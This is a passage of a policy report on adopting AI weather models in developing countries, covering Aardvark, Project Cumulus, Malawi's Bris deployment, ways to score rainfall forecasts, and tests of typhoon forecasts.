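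A simple correction of this kind cannot add a storm that the global model missed, and it may become inaccurate when the supplier upgrades the model. Someone then has to retrain the correction, which is a small task but easy to forget after a project ends.

Fine-tuning changes the network itself. Microsoft's Aurora is the best-known model designed for this. Like FastNet, it converts weather data into an internal form, moves that forward in time and converts the result back into a weather forecast. Developers first train the whole network on many kinds of weather and climate data. To give it a new task, such as forecasting air pollution, they add the necessary inputs and outputs and train it further on a smaller set of data. They hope that a network already trained on the general behaviour of the atmosphere will need fewer local examples.

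*Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning* (Smith, Pope and colleagues, 2026) lists Aurora among the AI models that match or outperform ECMWF's physics-based system. Gupta and colleagues found that Aurora and other models lost less than a day of lead time when started from HealDA. Neither result concerns tropical rain, so a weather service in West Africa would have to test Aurora against its own rain gauges before relying on it.

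Training a regional model gives finer detail. Smith and colleagues built one with a 6-kilometre grid over the United States inside a coarser global grid, using eight years of data. For temperature and wind near the ground, its forecasts a little over four days ahead were about as accurate as one-day forecasts from NOAA's global physics-based model. It was less accurate on rainfall amounts than HRRR, NOAA's regional physics-based model, because training it on squared error blurred its heaviest rain.

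The team then started the finished model from coarse global conditions instead of the detailed American ones. Its wind forecasts caught up with those from the detailed conditions within the first six-hour step, and its temperature forecasts took slightly longer. The network had evidently learned the local detail during training and no longer needed it in the starting conditions. This helps a country that cannot produce detailed starting conditions four times a day, but it would still need years of them to train the model. The American archive is good partly because it draws on so many weather stations. PAGASA has run a detailed physics-based model for years and may have the beginnings of such an archive if it kept the output.

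### Aardvark Weather

Aardvark Weather, from the University of Cambridge and its partners, produces local forecasts from measurements without running a physics-based model. Vaughan and colleagues divided it into three networks. The encoder takes readings from satellites, weather stations, ships and balloons and estimates the current weather on a grid of about 157 kilometres. It also receives maps of where measurements exist, so that a missing reading isn't mistaken for a value of zero. The processor then predicts the weather 24 hours later, and repeats this up to ten times. The decoder uses the gridded forecast to predict temperature and wind speed at individual weather stations.

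Many satellite records are too short to train all of Aardvark from scratch, so the researchers first trained the encoder to reproduce ERA5 from raw measurements, and the processor to predict one day of ERA5 from the day before. They then retrained the processor on the encoder's less accurate estimates, to adapt it to the errors in the input it would receive in daily use. Aardvark forecasts without a physics-based model, but its training still relied on one because ERA5 comes from such a model.

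Aardvark uses only about 8 per cent of the measurements available to conventional systems. It produces a complete forecast in about a second on four A100 chips, while ECMWF's main forecast takes about 1,000 node-hours.

In a test on 2018 data, Aardvark had smaller errors than NOAA's global model for several variables, including surface temperature, and came close to the accuracy of ECMWF's model at longer lead times. For the first eight days, it was less accurate than both models at forecasting the pressure pattern five kilometres up. The results at weather stations are more relevant to the UK's partners. In West Africa and the Pacific, Aardvark's temperature forecasts were more accurate than ECMWF's corrected forecasts at every lead time up to ten days. Its wind forecasts were generally better in West Africa and slightly worse in the Pacific.

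Vaughan and colleagues also fine-tuned all three networks together for one region at a time. This cut the error in day-ahead temperature forecasts for West Africa by 6 per cent, and the error in wind forecasts by 1 or 2 per cent. They compare this with an ECMWF upgrade that took a large team more than a year and improved surface forecasts by 2 to 6 per cent.

Aardvark's most serious gap for warnings is that it does not forecast rain. It also gave no measure of uncertainty until *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) turned it into an ensemble of 49 forecasts. Their average had errors 11 per cent smaller than the original model's. However, the ensemble's CRPS was still 71 per cent worse than that of ECMWF's ensemble one day ahead, and 9 to 17 per cent worse by day ten, so ECMWF's would be the better guide for deciding whether to evacuate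 a town the next day.

Almeida and colleagues also withheld one type of measurement at a time. Without IASI, a satellite instrument that senses temperature and moisture, the part of the spread that came from the observations rose by 66 to 84 per cent over the first four days. Withholding the balloons changed it by only about 1 per cent. Balloons could still be useful, since the team measured the spread of the forecasts rather than their errors, and Aardvark gives balloon data little weight.

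### Project Cumulus in Ghana and Senegal

The Foreign Office was paying for AI forecasting in Africa before it launched its partnership with the Met Office. It funds Project Cumulus with the Gates Foundation. The project was under way by January 2026, when the University of Leeds' *Using AI for weather prediction in West Africa* (2026) described its plans. The Alan Turing Institute leads the project with the universities of Leeds and Cambridge. A university and the national weather service take part from each African country: KNUST and GMet in Ghana, and UCAD and ANACIM in Senegal. The Met Office and ECMWF advise the project. The partners' announcements give no budget.

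Cumulus is mainly for farmers and is meant to forecast the weather two to six weeks ahead. One of its chief aims is to predict when the rainy season will start, because a farmer who plants after a false start to the rains can lose the seed. The project draws on both Aardvark and Aurora, but Aardvark stops at ten days and does not forecast rain, so the team has to extend its range and add rainfall. Forecasting several weeks ahead is also hard for any model, because the starting conditions are of little use in predicting weather that far ahead.

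The staffing plan on the University of Leeds' *CUMULUS Project* page is sensible, because two research fellows are based at the African universities and spend time in the weather services. The team also planned to run basic AI forecasts at both universities early, to find practical problems before finishing the science. In April 2026, scientists from the project met forecasters in Accra to learn how GMet works. Richard Turner of Cambridge told the meeting that Cumulus is part of a larger Gates Foundation programme, Nimbus, which is trying several approaches to AI forecasting (GMet, 2026).

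Researchers and forecasters from both countries later spent four weeks in Leeds working on detailed rainfall forecasts and adding temperature, wind and humidity to the models. Stephen Amankwah of GMet said the aim was to tell people which districts would get rain and how much. The team plans to move the project from development to daily use by March 2027. Owain Harris, a Leeds researcher, says in the University of Leeds' *West African partners visit Leeds for key collaboration* that success would mean partners in Ghana and Senegal owning the system and running it themselves.

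The partners have so far described meetings, training and model development but given no accuracy scores, which is reasonable at this stage. By mid-2027 there should be a comparison of the models with climatology and ECMWF's long-range forecasts, using rainy seasons left out of the training data.

### Norway's work with Malawi

Norway and Malawi gave forecasters a working model sooner. Work on the project began in April 2025, and the model has run at Malawi's weather service since February 2026. WMO's *CREWS Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Early Warnings for All (EW4ALL) Malawi Project* (2026) lists the investment as 245,000 Swiss francs, or roughly $300,000. MET Norway acknowledges that having worked with Malawi's weather service since 2019 helped.

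The team saved time by adapting Bris, MET Norway's AI model. Its developers had trained it on 43 years of ERA5 and then on three and a half years of detailed Nordic and global data. For Malawi, the team moved the detailed part of the grid to southern Africa and fed the model global data interpolated to the finer spacing. ECMWF supplied Forecast-in-a-Box, software that prepares the starting conditions, runs the model and draws the maps. A ten-day forecast takes 19 minutes on a Mac Studio desktop computer and two minutes on part of a data-centre chip.

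*Bris and Forecast-in-a-Box*, by Østvand, Futsæter and colleagues, reports that during heavy rain in December 2025, Bris spread the rain over too wide an area and may have forecast winds that were too weak. Its temperature forecasts were also less accurate than the team had first thought. The developers have not yet refined the model with Malawian data, so it still applies fine detail learned largely from Nordic weather. They want more systematic testing, especially of extreme events.

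Malawi's forecasters also asked for better maintenance of instruments and data, and for tools that connect a forecast to its effects on people. SOFF is spending $3.8 million there to repair four surface stations and install the country's first balloon station in 15 years, according to WMO's *Key Takeaways from the Learning Session* (2026). That is about thirteen times the cost of the AI project. The ratio would differ elsewhere, but the model will probably cost the British partnership much less than the other work.

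Cumulus is attempting something harder than the Malawi project, so its slower pace is not a fault in itself. But Malawi's forecasters have already found problems that no test in Oslo would have shown to be important, and forecasters in Ghana and Senegal would benefit from starting just as early.

### Who controls the model

A weather service can run a model every day and still depend entirely on the organisation that supplied it. The licence largely determines how dependent the service is. The service needs permission to change the trained network and to keep using it after the project ends. It should also check for a ban on commercial use, which could stop it from selling tailored forecasts to businesses. The Foreign Office has promised to share models but has not published any terms, and the Cumulus partners have not mentioned a licence in their announcements.

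Open release makes it possible for others to adapt a model without its developers' help. Aardvark's developers published its trained networks and training data, which allowed Almeida and colleagues in Berlin, who had no part in building it, to retrain it and improve its forecasts. They are specialists in machine learning, and a weather service would need similar skills.

Local measurements give a weather service some bargaining power, because a foreign developer cannot tune a model to a country without them. Under WMO's standard, governments must share basic readings but can set conditions on other data, such as dense rain-gauge records. PAGASA's agreement with Atmo shows that such exchanges already happen. A good agreement would specify whether the developer may use the data in products for other customers, and would give the weather service a copy of any network trained on the data. The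 two sides should agree on these terms before training, because a country's data is hard to remove from a network afterwards.

A weather service also has to choose where to run the model. When Cyclone Jude reached southern Malawi in March 2025, a power shortage stopped the weather service from running its physics-based model. A model in a foreign data centre would have kept running, but forecasters would have needed power and an internet connection to see its forecasts, and someone would have had to pay the bill each month. The safest arrangement is probably a small local computer with backup power and a second copy of the model in the cloud. Both copies would still need starting conditions from abroad, so the service should have access to more than one supplier.

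Retraining is the hardest part to hand over. European weather services share the work through ECMWF's Machine Learning Project, in which ECMWF pays national services to develop models together. The Met Office takes part, and Morocco joined in January 2026. The project is open only to ECMWF's member and co-operating states, so Ghana, Malawi and the Philippines are not eligible. The UK could help set up a similar project among its partners, so that Ghana's service could ask Senegal's for help if a key scientist left.

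Before British scientists leave a country, local staff should retrain the model on a new year of measurements without help and then use it through a rainy season. If they cannot, the UK should keep paying for training and support until they can.

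## Testing rainfall forecasts against local measurements

A model can run reliably every day in Accra or Manila and still be poor at forecasting rain there. Developers usually report errors averaged over the whole globe, mostly for pressure, temperature and wind, which change gradually over distance. Tropical rain often falls from thunderstorms that soak one village and miss the next. If a storm drops 50 millimetres on a square 5 kilometres across, and the rest of a grid box 25 kilometres across stays dry, the average for the box is 2 millimetres. A forecast of 2 millimetres would get a perfect score against that average, even though nowhere in the box received that amount.

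ECMWF's physics-based model has a finer grid, with points 9 kilometres apart, but even that is too coarse to resolve the rising air that produces African rain. Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026), in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, put the typical scale of this rising air at about 4 kilometres.

Most AI models also learn from ERA5, whose rainfall has known errors over Africa. Its rainfall has a similar problem over South-East Asia. *Do Climate Models Need Microphysical and Convective Parameterizations* (2026) compares ERA5 with satellite estimates of the heaviest daily rain over the region's islands and seas between 2022 and 2024. The most extreme rain covered a smaller area in ERA5 than in the satellite data. An AI model could therefore match ERA5 closely and still forecast too little of the rain that causes floods.

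Satellite rainfall estimates also contain errors. *PARDIG* (2026) compared its own satellite product and NASA's widely used IMERG with hourly readings from 36,678 rain gauges. For rain of at least 1 millimetre an hour, the new product's critical success index (CSI), which is hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, was 0.36 on average and IMERG's was about 0.24, even though both were estimating rain that had already fallen. Some disagreement is inevitable, because a gauge samples a spot the size of a dinner plate while a satellite estimate covers many square kilometres. Daily totals are easier to estimate than hourly ones, but a weather service should still check forecasts against its own gauges wherever it has them.

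### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for an ensemble is the CRPS, which is the members' average distance from the outcome minus half their average distance from each other. Suppose four members forecast 0, 0, 10 and 20 millimetres, and 10 millimetres fall. Their errors are 10, 10, 0 and 10, which average 7.5. Comparing every member with every member, including itself, gives 16 differences that add up to 140, so their average is 8.75 and half of that is 4.375. The CRPS is 7.5 − 4.375 = 3.125 millimetres. A single forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is its error, and a forecast of 0 millimetres would score 10, which is much worse.

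A second way of writing the CRPS gives the same answer and makes its meaning clearer:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − H(z))² dz

F(z) is the forecast chance that no more than z millimetres will fall. H(z) is 0 if z is less than the amount that fell and 1 otherwise. In the example, the ensemble gives a 50 per cent chance that the rainfall will stay below any amount between 0 and 10 millimetres, which adds 0.5² × 10 = 2.5 to the score. Between 10 and 20 millimetres the chance is 75 per cent, whereas a perfect forecast would give 100, which adds 0.25² × 10 = 0.625. The score is again 3.125. The CRPS therefore measures the error in the forecast probabilities across all amounts of rain.

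A skill score compares two forecasts by dividing one CRPS by the other and subtracting the result from 1. For the ensemble and the forecast of no rain, it is 1 − 3.125/10, or about 0.69, which means the ensemble's CRPS was about 69 per cent lower. The comparison is useful only when averaged over many days, since the forecast of no rain would have been perfect on a dry day.

A forecast can also be more accurate than a poor one and still be useless. If one model has an average error of 5 millimetres and another 4.5, the second has a skill score of 0.1 against the first. But if climatology, a forecast based only on past rainfall, has an average error of 4 millimetres, it is more accurate than both models.

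Such a table can be hard to improve on. *RainCheck* (Alve, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested machine-learning methods on records from 35 weather stations in Bangladesh between 1948 and 2014. The station and month alone were enough to sort months into high-rainfall and other months with 88.4 per cent accuracy. In tests on later years, no machine-learning method improved on this by more than 0.8 percentage points.

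They also showed how a careless test can hide the problem. If researchers pick the test days at random, a model may have been trained on that day's rainfall at a neighbouring station. A method that used only the calendar scored 0.889 for next-day rain in such a test, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When tested on future years, it scored 0.835, below climatology's 0.859. These methods are far simpler than a global AI weather model, but a weather service could make the same mistake when testing either.

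Forecast probabilities should also be calibrated, which means that rain falls on about 60 per cent of the days given a 60 per cent chance. Calibration isn't enough by itself. A forecaster who gives the usual chance of rain every day will be well calibrated and tell people nothing new. A useful forecast also gives higher chances before wet days than before dry ones. Nath and colleagues separate these qualities by splitting the score:

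R = (R − C) − (K − C) + K

R is the model's raw CRPS, C is its CRPS after the best available statistical correction, and K is the CRPS of climatology. R − C is the error that correction removes, and K − C is the corrected model's improvement over climatology. If R is 5, C is 3.5 and K is 4, the raw model performs worse than climatology but the corrected model performs better. In that case, a weather service that tested only the raw output would reject a useful model.

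### AI and physics over Africa

In September 2026, Nath and colleagues published a comparison of three Google DeepMind models, GraphCast, GenCast and FGN, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts. They scored forecasts made one to nine days ahead for rainfall from 2020 to 2025, but had no ECMWF data for 2023 and no FGN data before 2022.

Africa has too few rain gauges to check a forecast everywhere, so the researchers used three datasets that combine satellite and gauge measurements: IMERG; CHIRPS, which is popular for monitoring drought; and RFEv2, which NOAA developed for famine warnings. They scored the models against each dataset separately. All three rely on satellites and may share some errors, but a result that holds for all of them is less likely to come from a fault in one.

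The researchers applied the same post-processing to all four models. For each forecast amount, the method estimates the range of rainfall that followed similar forecasts in other years. It requires only that a higher forecast never lower the chance of heavy rain. The researchers fitted it separately for each model, lead time, dataset and climate zone, and tested it on pairs of years they had left out. The method turned GraphCast's single forecast into a range of probabilities that they could compare fairly with the ensembles.

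In wet regions, the AI models GraphCast and FGN had a median gain of about 5 per cent over ECMWF's ensemble for most seasons, datasets and lead times. That would cut a score of 4 millimetres to 3.8, which is useful but would be hard for a farmer to notice. The median covers only places where the difference was statistically significant, and with the CHIRPS dataset it was not significant across most of the continent, so the typical gain across Africa is probably smaller.

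The gain also varied considerably by region. Measured against IMERG, it was about 7 to 10 per cent in parts of eastern and southern Africa outside the June-to-September season, and 3 to 5 per cent in the Congo Basin. Around Cameroon and Gabon, it exceeded 15 per cent one day ahead between June and September but soon fell to 2 to 5 per cent at longer lead times. In the same months, when West Africa has its main rains, ECMWF's ensemble stopped beating climatology five to seven days ahead. The AI models continued to beat it until about day seven or later, depending on the dataset.

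The physics-based model did better against CHIRPS and RFEv2 in dry areas above 2,000 metres, probably because its finer grid represents mountains better. The models differed little in wet areas at that height. A weather service in the Ethiopian Highlands would have much less reason to switch than one on the coast of Kenya.

Results can depend heavily on the choice of rainfall dataset. When forecasts were scored against CHIRPS and averaged over wet and dry areas together, every model except GraphCast did worse than climatology. CHIRPS records no rain at all in places where the long-term average is zero, which favours a model that readily forecasts completely dry days. GraphCast's advantage on CHIRPS may therefore come from this feature of the dataset, and only a comparison with rain gauges could show whether it does.

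After correction, GraphCast was almost as good as FGN, though FGN's advantage was more reliable at longer lead times. A weather service with limited computing power could therefore get useful rain probabilities from a single corrected forecast. It would still want an ensemble for river floods, because the correction gives the chance of rain at each place separately, while a flood forecaster needs to know whether heavy rain will fall across the whole river basin at once.

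The study has some weaknesses as a guide to buying a model. Google DeepMind had fine-tuned the models on data from as late as 2022, which overlaps with the test period. Nath and colleagues addressed this by using only 2024 and 2025 for their regional maps, and the gains remained. During the test, in June 2023, ECMWF also cut its model's grid spacing from about 18 to 9 kilometres and changed how the model calculates rain, so part of the comparison is with a version nobody uses any more. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, paid for the study. Nath and colleagues state that the funder had no role in the design, but they also thank researchers from Google DeepMind for advice on it. An independent repeat would be valuable, preferably one that uses gauges and scores extreme rain separately.

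### Heavy rain

Days of extreme rain are rare, so they have little effect on an average CRPS. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) proposes a weighted CRPS that puts more emphasis on them. Studies that look at heavy rain directly have reached different conclusions in different places.

In Hong Kong, Ho, Leung and colleagues (2026) found that some AI models matched or beat ECMWF's physics-based model on daily rain in 2024, especially in heavier events. By contrast, ECMWF's *Evaluating rainfall forecasts in Ecuador* reports that AI did better on broad statistics but physics-based models did better at extreme rain. National averages can also hide poor local results. In an Indian study in *MAUSAM* (2025), AI forecasts of the next day's rain averaged over the country agreed closely with gauges, but all the models reproduced the heaviest rain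 poorly in Maharashtra, the state that includes Mumbai.

Training on satellite rainfall data may improve AI rainfall forecasts. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (2026) introduces Laxmi, a model trained this way, and tests it on ten storms that reached India between March 2024 and September 2025. Laxmi did better overall than ECMWF's physics-based and AI ensembles. At the highest threshold, 250 millimetres a day, Laxmi gave the best forecast for five storms and the physics-based ensemble did for the other five. Ten storms are too few to show which better forecasts the rain that causes the worst floods.

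An example from South-East Asia shows why the threshold matters. In November 2025, 613 millimetres of rain fell in two days in Sumatra, Indonesia. Weathernews (2025) compared forecasts from seven global models, issued 12 hours before those two days began. Many predicted more than 100 millimetres and would pass a test set at that threshold. All seven would fail a test set at 300, because the highest forecast, from ECMWF's AI model, was 239.5. A disaster agency might open shelters after a forecast of 240 millimetres, but it would plan very differently for 600.

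Cris Gino Mesias and Gerry Bagtasa of the University of the Philippines used the tracks of past cyclones to build an AI model that predicts cyclone rainfall (Cariaso, 2025, *Climate experts develop AI model to predict cyclone rainfall*). Bagtasa told The Philippine Star that it was about as skilful as the physics-based model his team regularly uses, and better for extreme rain. The model depends on the cyclone's track, so in live use any error in the predicted track would affect the rain forecast. PAGASA could include it as an inexpensive comparison when testing the British model, at least for storms.

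### The next few hours

Thunderstorms can form and disappear within an hour, so a forecaster warning of a flash flood needs frequent updates. Meteorologists call a forecast for the next few hours a nowcast. The best nowcasts normally use radar, which many developing countries lack.

Google's Global MetNet relies mainly on satellites instead. It combines images from seven satellites with ECMWF's latest forecast to predict rain for the next 12 hours at 15-minute intervals, on a grid of about 5 kilometres (Agrawal, Hassen and colleagues, 2025, *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting*). The main training data came from a rain-measuring satellite that passes over the same place only about once every two and a half days.

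In tests from June 2023 to May 2024, Global MetNet beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast at every lead time and rain rate. Its critical success index (CSI) for drizzle was about 0.18 higher worldwide in the first hour. Its scores in the tropics mostly matched or exceeded the ECMWF forecast's scores in the middle latitudes, where rain is easier to forecast. Adding radar data improved its forecasts only in places that had radar.

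Some of this advantage comes from fresher data. An ECMWF forecast takes about six hours to arrive, and Agrawal and colleagues compared the forecasts a forecaster could have seen at the same moment. This is the right comparison for somebody issuing a warning, but it doesn't prove that a neural network simulates storms better. A version of the system that used only ECMWF's forecasts did better than the uncorrected forecasts but worse than the full system, so the satellite images evidently helped.

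On 24 April 2024, ECMWF's forecast almost completely missed a large storm in West Africa that Global MetNet predicted well. Global MetNet's main fault is that it forecasts heavy rain too often. When Cyclone Remal approached Bangladesh and India in May 2024, it wrongly forecast heavy rain in the gaps between the rain bands. Agrawal and colleagues argue that forecasting too much rain is safer than forecasting too little, which is true of a single storm but less clear over a season of false alarms. They chose the probability threshold for forecasting rain that gave the highest critical success index (CSI), but found that a different threshold could reduce the bias with little loss in CSI, so a weather service should choose the threshold itself.

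Forecasts of the most intense storms lose their skill much sooner. *IMPA-Net* (2026) compares eight radar-based methods of forecasting up to two hours ahead. Most of the neural networks had almost no skill at locating severe storms after 48 to 72 minutes. The best one detected about 35 per cent of the intense radar echoes at the start, but only 2.4 per cent after two hours. A forecaster may be able to predict that severe storms are likely across a province this afternoon, but can rarely tell more than an hour ahead which towns they will hit.

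SATcast may be a useful starting point for the Philippines. *Skillful Nowcasting of Convective Clouds With a Cascade Diffusion Model* (2025) tests it on 512 cases from September to December 2022, over a region that includes the whole country. For 24 hours ahead, it outperformed both a forecast of no change and a method that moves clouds along their recent path. But SATcast predicts the temperature of cloud tops, and a cold cloud does not always bring heavy rain. PAGASA would have to compare SATcast's forecasts with rain gauge readings before using the model for flood warnings.

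WMO is running a pilot project to bring AI nowcasting to more weather services. WMO's *AI-Powered Nowcasting is a game changer for weather prediction and early warnings* (2025) reports that participants at a workshop in South Korea in September 2025 called for open-source code, technical guidelines and stronger regional centres. The British partnership could work through this project instead of building its own nowcasting system.

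### Two to six weeks ahead

The forecasts farmers need, several weeks ahead, depend more on slow changes in the ocean and tropical winds than on the starting conditions. *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (de Burgh-Day, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GraphCast and Nvidia's FourCastNetV2 at these lead times for Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. Both models were designed for forecasts of up to about ten days.

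Few years of data fell outside the AI models' training period, so the researchers ran two tests. The first used 456 forecasts from 1981 to 2018, a large sample that overlapped with the training data. The second used 60 forecasts from January 2022 to June 2024, all outside that data. The physics-based models used for comparison were the Bureau's seasonal system in the first test and a newer Met Office model in the second, each with nine ensemble members.

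Of the two AI models, only GraphCast forecasts rain. In the long test, its weekly rainfall forecasts were slightly better than the physics-based system's in week one but worse by week three. In weeks three and four, both AI models were about as good as one member of the physics-based ensemble across the variables tested, while the average of all nine members did best. Averaging cancels much of the detail that no model can predict so far ahead. Unlike the AI models, the physics-based models also simulate the ocean.

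The results are less encouraging for the Philippines. Much of the predictable variation in tropical rain comes from the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a pattern of cloud and wind that moves east around the tropics every 30 to 60 days. After about two weeks, GraphCast made the pattern too strong and, on average, moved it too slowly. Its wind forecasts also had large errors over South-East Asia. Its forecasts of the pattern were much worse for years outside its training data, partly because that period was too short for the researchers to correct its usual errors. The researchers scored all the forecasts against ERA5, so the results are little evidence of how well GraphCast predicts the rain measured by local gauges.

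Newer models may do better. de Burgh-Day and colleagues cite research in which an ensemble version of ECMWF's AI model roughly matched its physics-based system at these lead times, after the researchers removed both models' usual errors. India has sent AI forecasts to farmers. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes the tests of monsoon-arrival predictions that guided the agriculture ministry's choice of models for 2025. That year the monsoon reached southern India very early and then stalled. In forecasts issued on 20 May for the next 35 days, both ECMWF's AI model and NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physics with machine learning, predicted the early rain and the dry spell that followed.

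That warning of a false start to the rains was useful, but it covered only one season. It will take several seasons to tell whether Project Cumulus's forecasts are a better guide than the usual planting dates.

### A test a weather service could run

A supplier can usually find some region, season or score on which its model outperforms others, so the service should set its pass marks in advance. The table describes a test that a small team could run with rain-gauge records and an office computer.

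| Check | What to do | Result that should stop adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Compare the new model with climatology and the current forecast, correcting both forecasts in the same way | It fails to beat both at the lead time people need |
| Seasons | Use at least two full years after the end of training and fine-tuning, and score each season separately | Its advantage disappears in the rainy season |
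| Measurements | Use gauges left out of training and correction, with separate scores for coasts, plains and high ground | It is clearly worse where many people face floods |
| Probabilities | Check how often rain fell after forecasts of 20, 50 and 80 per cent | The probabilities remain badly wrong after correction |
| Event thresholds | Count hits, misses and false alarms at the amounts that cause local floods | It misses more floods than the current forecast for the same number of false alarms |
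| Live trial | Run it beside the current forecast for a full rainy season, and save every forecast as it arrives | Forecasts often arrive too late to use, or scores fall well below those in the earlier test |

AI forecasts should be compared with the best forecast currently available, because beating a coarse global model would be a much easier test. For the Philippines, the best forecast might come from a physics-based ensemble with a grid fine enough to represent large storms. Ferrett, Frame and colleagues studied forecasts of this kind with a Met Office scientist in *Evaluating convection-permitting ensemble forecasts of precipitation over Southeast Asia*.

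Flood thresholds need the most care because so few events reach them. If each of 50 gauges records 100 millimetres in a day about once a year, a year's trial gives about 50 such readings, but most may come from three or four storms. The service should therefore count storms as well as gauges. *Performance Evaluation of the WeatherEx Forecasting System (WFS) for Extreme Monsoon Rainfall* (2026) uses 108 pairs of forecasts and measurements, all from a single episode in Kerala, in southern India. It warns against treating the result as a measure of general skill and recommends testing over several monsoon seasons. A service with only a few floods on record can include records from similar districts or delay its decision.

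The live trial matters even if the model does well on past data. Each time developers retrain a model on recent weather, fewer unseen years remain for testing it. A forecast saved before the rain falls avoids that problem. Nath and colleagues also cite ECMWF research showing that a change to the physics-based system that supplies the starting conditions can make a fine-tuned AI model less accurate, even if the AI model itself is unchanged. The trial should therefore continue in the background after adoption, with a new comparison after every upgrade. Shin, Choi and Park (2026) report in *Operational Application and Performance Evaluation of AI-based Weather Prediction Models* that South Korea's weather service has run GraphCast and two other AI models from three sets of starting conditions since 2024. A smaller service could run one model using starting conditions from two sources.

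A model that fails one of these checks may still be useful for some purposes. PAGASA might find that a British model predicts dry days well but misses cloudbursts over Manila. It could then use the model to advise rice farmers but keep using its existing forecasts for flood warnings.

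## Testing forecasts of typhoons and record-breaking weather

A typhoon forecast has to predict the storm's track, wind strength, rain and storm surge accurately. A model can forecast one of these well and another poorly, though errors in track and wind carry over into the surge forecast. AI models soon matched the best physics-based models on track. Wind strength took longer, and as late as 2023 the leading AI models forecast it less accurately than a simple statistical rule.

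### Why track is easier than strength

A typhoon mostly moves with the winds around it. In the western Pacific, those winds depend on weather systems thousands of kilometres across, such as the subtropical high, an area of high pressure over the ocean. Even a coarse grid can represent systems that large.

*Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (Pu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) used the Chinese AI model FuXi to look for the small changes in starting conditions that would most alter a typhoon forecast five days later. Conditions far from the storm mattered more than those close to it. The same changes also grew quickly in a physics-based model, so the result is not specific to FuXi.

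A typhoon's strength depends much more on what happens near the centre, where the sea supplies heat and moisture to the thunderstorms around the eye. The strongest winds typically blow about 40 kilometres from the centre. GraphCast's 28-kilometre grid has only one or two points in that distance, and the 104-kilometre grid of the Met Office's FastNet can miss the core altogether. Peak winds are also too low in the training data, ERA5, so a network that reproduced it perfectly would still forecast typhoons that are too weak.

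Blurring makes this worse, as DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* using an idealised storm with peak winds of about 99 kilometres an hour. They moved the storm 15 kilometres, about as much as AI track errors grow every six hours, and calculated which strength and size would give the misplaced storm the smallest squared error. The result was a weaker, broader storm. They repeated the step 28 times to imitate a seven-day forecast, and the storm ended up about as weak as those in real AI forecasts. Storms in the real forecasts weakened faster in the first day, probably because the models were also trained on ERA5's weak winds.

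### Four AI models and the storms of 2023

DeMaria and colleagues also tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two versions of Nvidia's FourCastNet on every tropical cyclone north of the equator between May and November 2023. They scored more than 1,200 forecasts by the rules the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) uses for its own forecasts. None of the models had been trained on data from 2023, and all started from the American weather service's estimate of the state of the atmosphere.

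Every model except the older FourCastNet predicted typhoon tracks about as accurately as ECMWF's physics-based model. Their errors averaged about 300 kilometres five days ahead. GraphCast did best from day four onwards, with errors up to 13 per cent smaller than ECMWF's, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The wind forecasts were poor, and nearly all of them were too low. Errors grew quickly in the first day and levelled off at about 74 kilometres an hour after three days. A forecast too low by that much would predict 126 kilometres an hour for a 200-kilometre-an-hour typhoon. Because the force of wind on a wall rises with the square of its speed, the real typhoon would push about two and a half times as hard as the predicted one.

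Forecasters rarely use a model's raw output like this. A run that starts from noon measurements isn't ready when the noon forecast is due, so the US National Hurricane Center takes the run from six hours earlier and shifts it to match the storm's present position and strength. If the older run puts the current winds 30 kilometres an hour too low, the adjustment also adds 30 to the wind speeds forecast for later hours.

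This adjustment removed much of the AI models' error, but in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, their wind forecasts were still less accurate than a baseline calculated from past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour. Their track forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones for the first three days. After that, all but the older FourCastNet were more accurate, and GraphCast's five-day track error was 28 per cent smaller than that of the best physics-based model.

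In the published version of the study, DeMaria and colleagues also started the AI models from ECMWF's estimate of the atmosphere. The track forecasts improved significantly, but the wind forecasts hardly changed. Better measurements would therefore help a forecaster in Manila predict where a typhoon will go, but would do little to correct these models' wind forecasts.

### Live results from 2025

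The NHC first used AI models in live forecasting in 2025. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared Google DeepMind's cyclone model with the official forecasts and other models on the same storms. The table shows their average errors, converted from nautical miles and knots.

| Ocean and lead time | Track error: DeepMind | Track error: official forecast | Track error: ECMWF physics-based | Wind error: DeepMind | Wind error: official forecast | Wind error: ECMWF physics-based |
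|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 49 km | 58 km | 70 km | 17 km/h | 17 km/h | 27 km/h |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 123 km | 151 km | 190 km | 27 km/h | 27 km/h | 55 km/h |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 321 km | 312 km | 323 km | 41 km/h | 38 km/h | 65 km/h |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 51 km | 51 km | 65 km | 16 km/h | 15 km/h | 23 km/h |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 84 km | 97 km | 131 km | 24 km/h | 19 km/h | 38 km/h |
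| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 162 km | 207 km | 252 km | 31 km/h | 26 km/h | 48 km/h |

The wind results are the larger advance. Two years earlier, AI models had been less accurate than the statistical baseline. DeepMind's three-day wind error in the Atlantic was less than half the baseline's and equal to the official forecasters'. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasters were still more accurate than DeepMind, and an American regional hurricane model had the smallest five-day error, 22 kilometres an hour.

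These figures come from one season and two oceans. The five-day figures are based on only 59 Atlantic and 49 eastern Pacific forecasts, many of them for the same few storms. The figures for DeepMind's model also exclude the start of the season. NHC forecasters could see AI guidance, which may have improved the official forecasts in the table.

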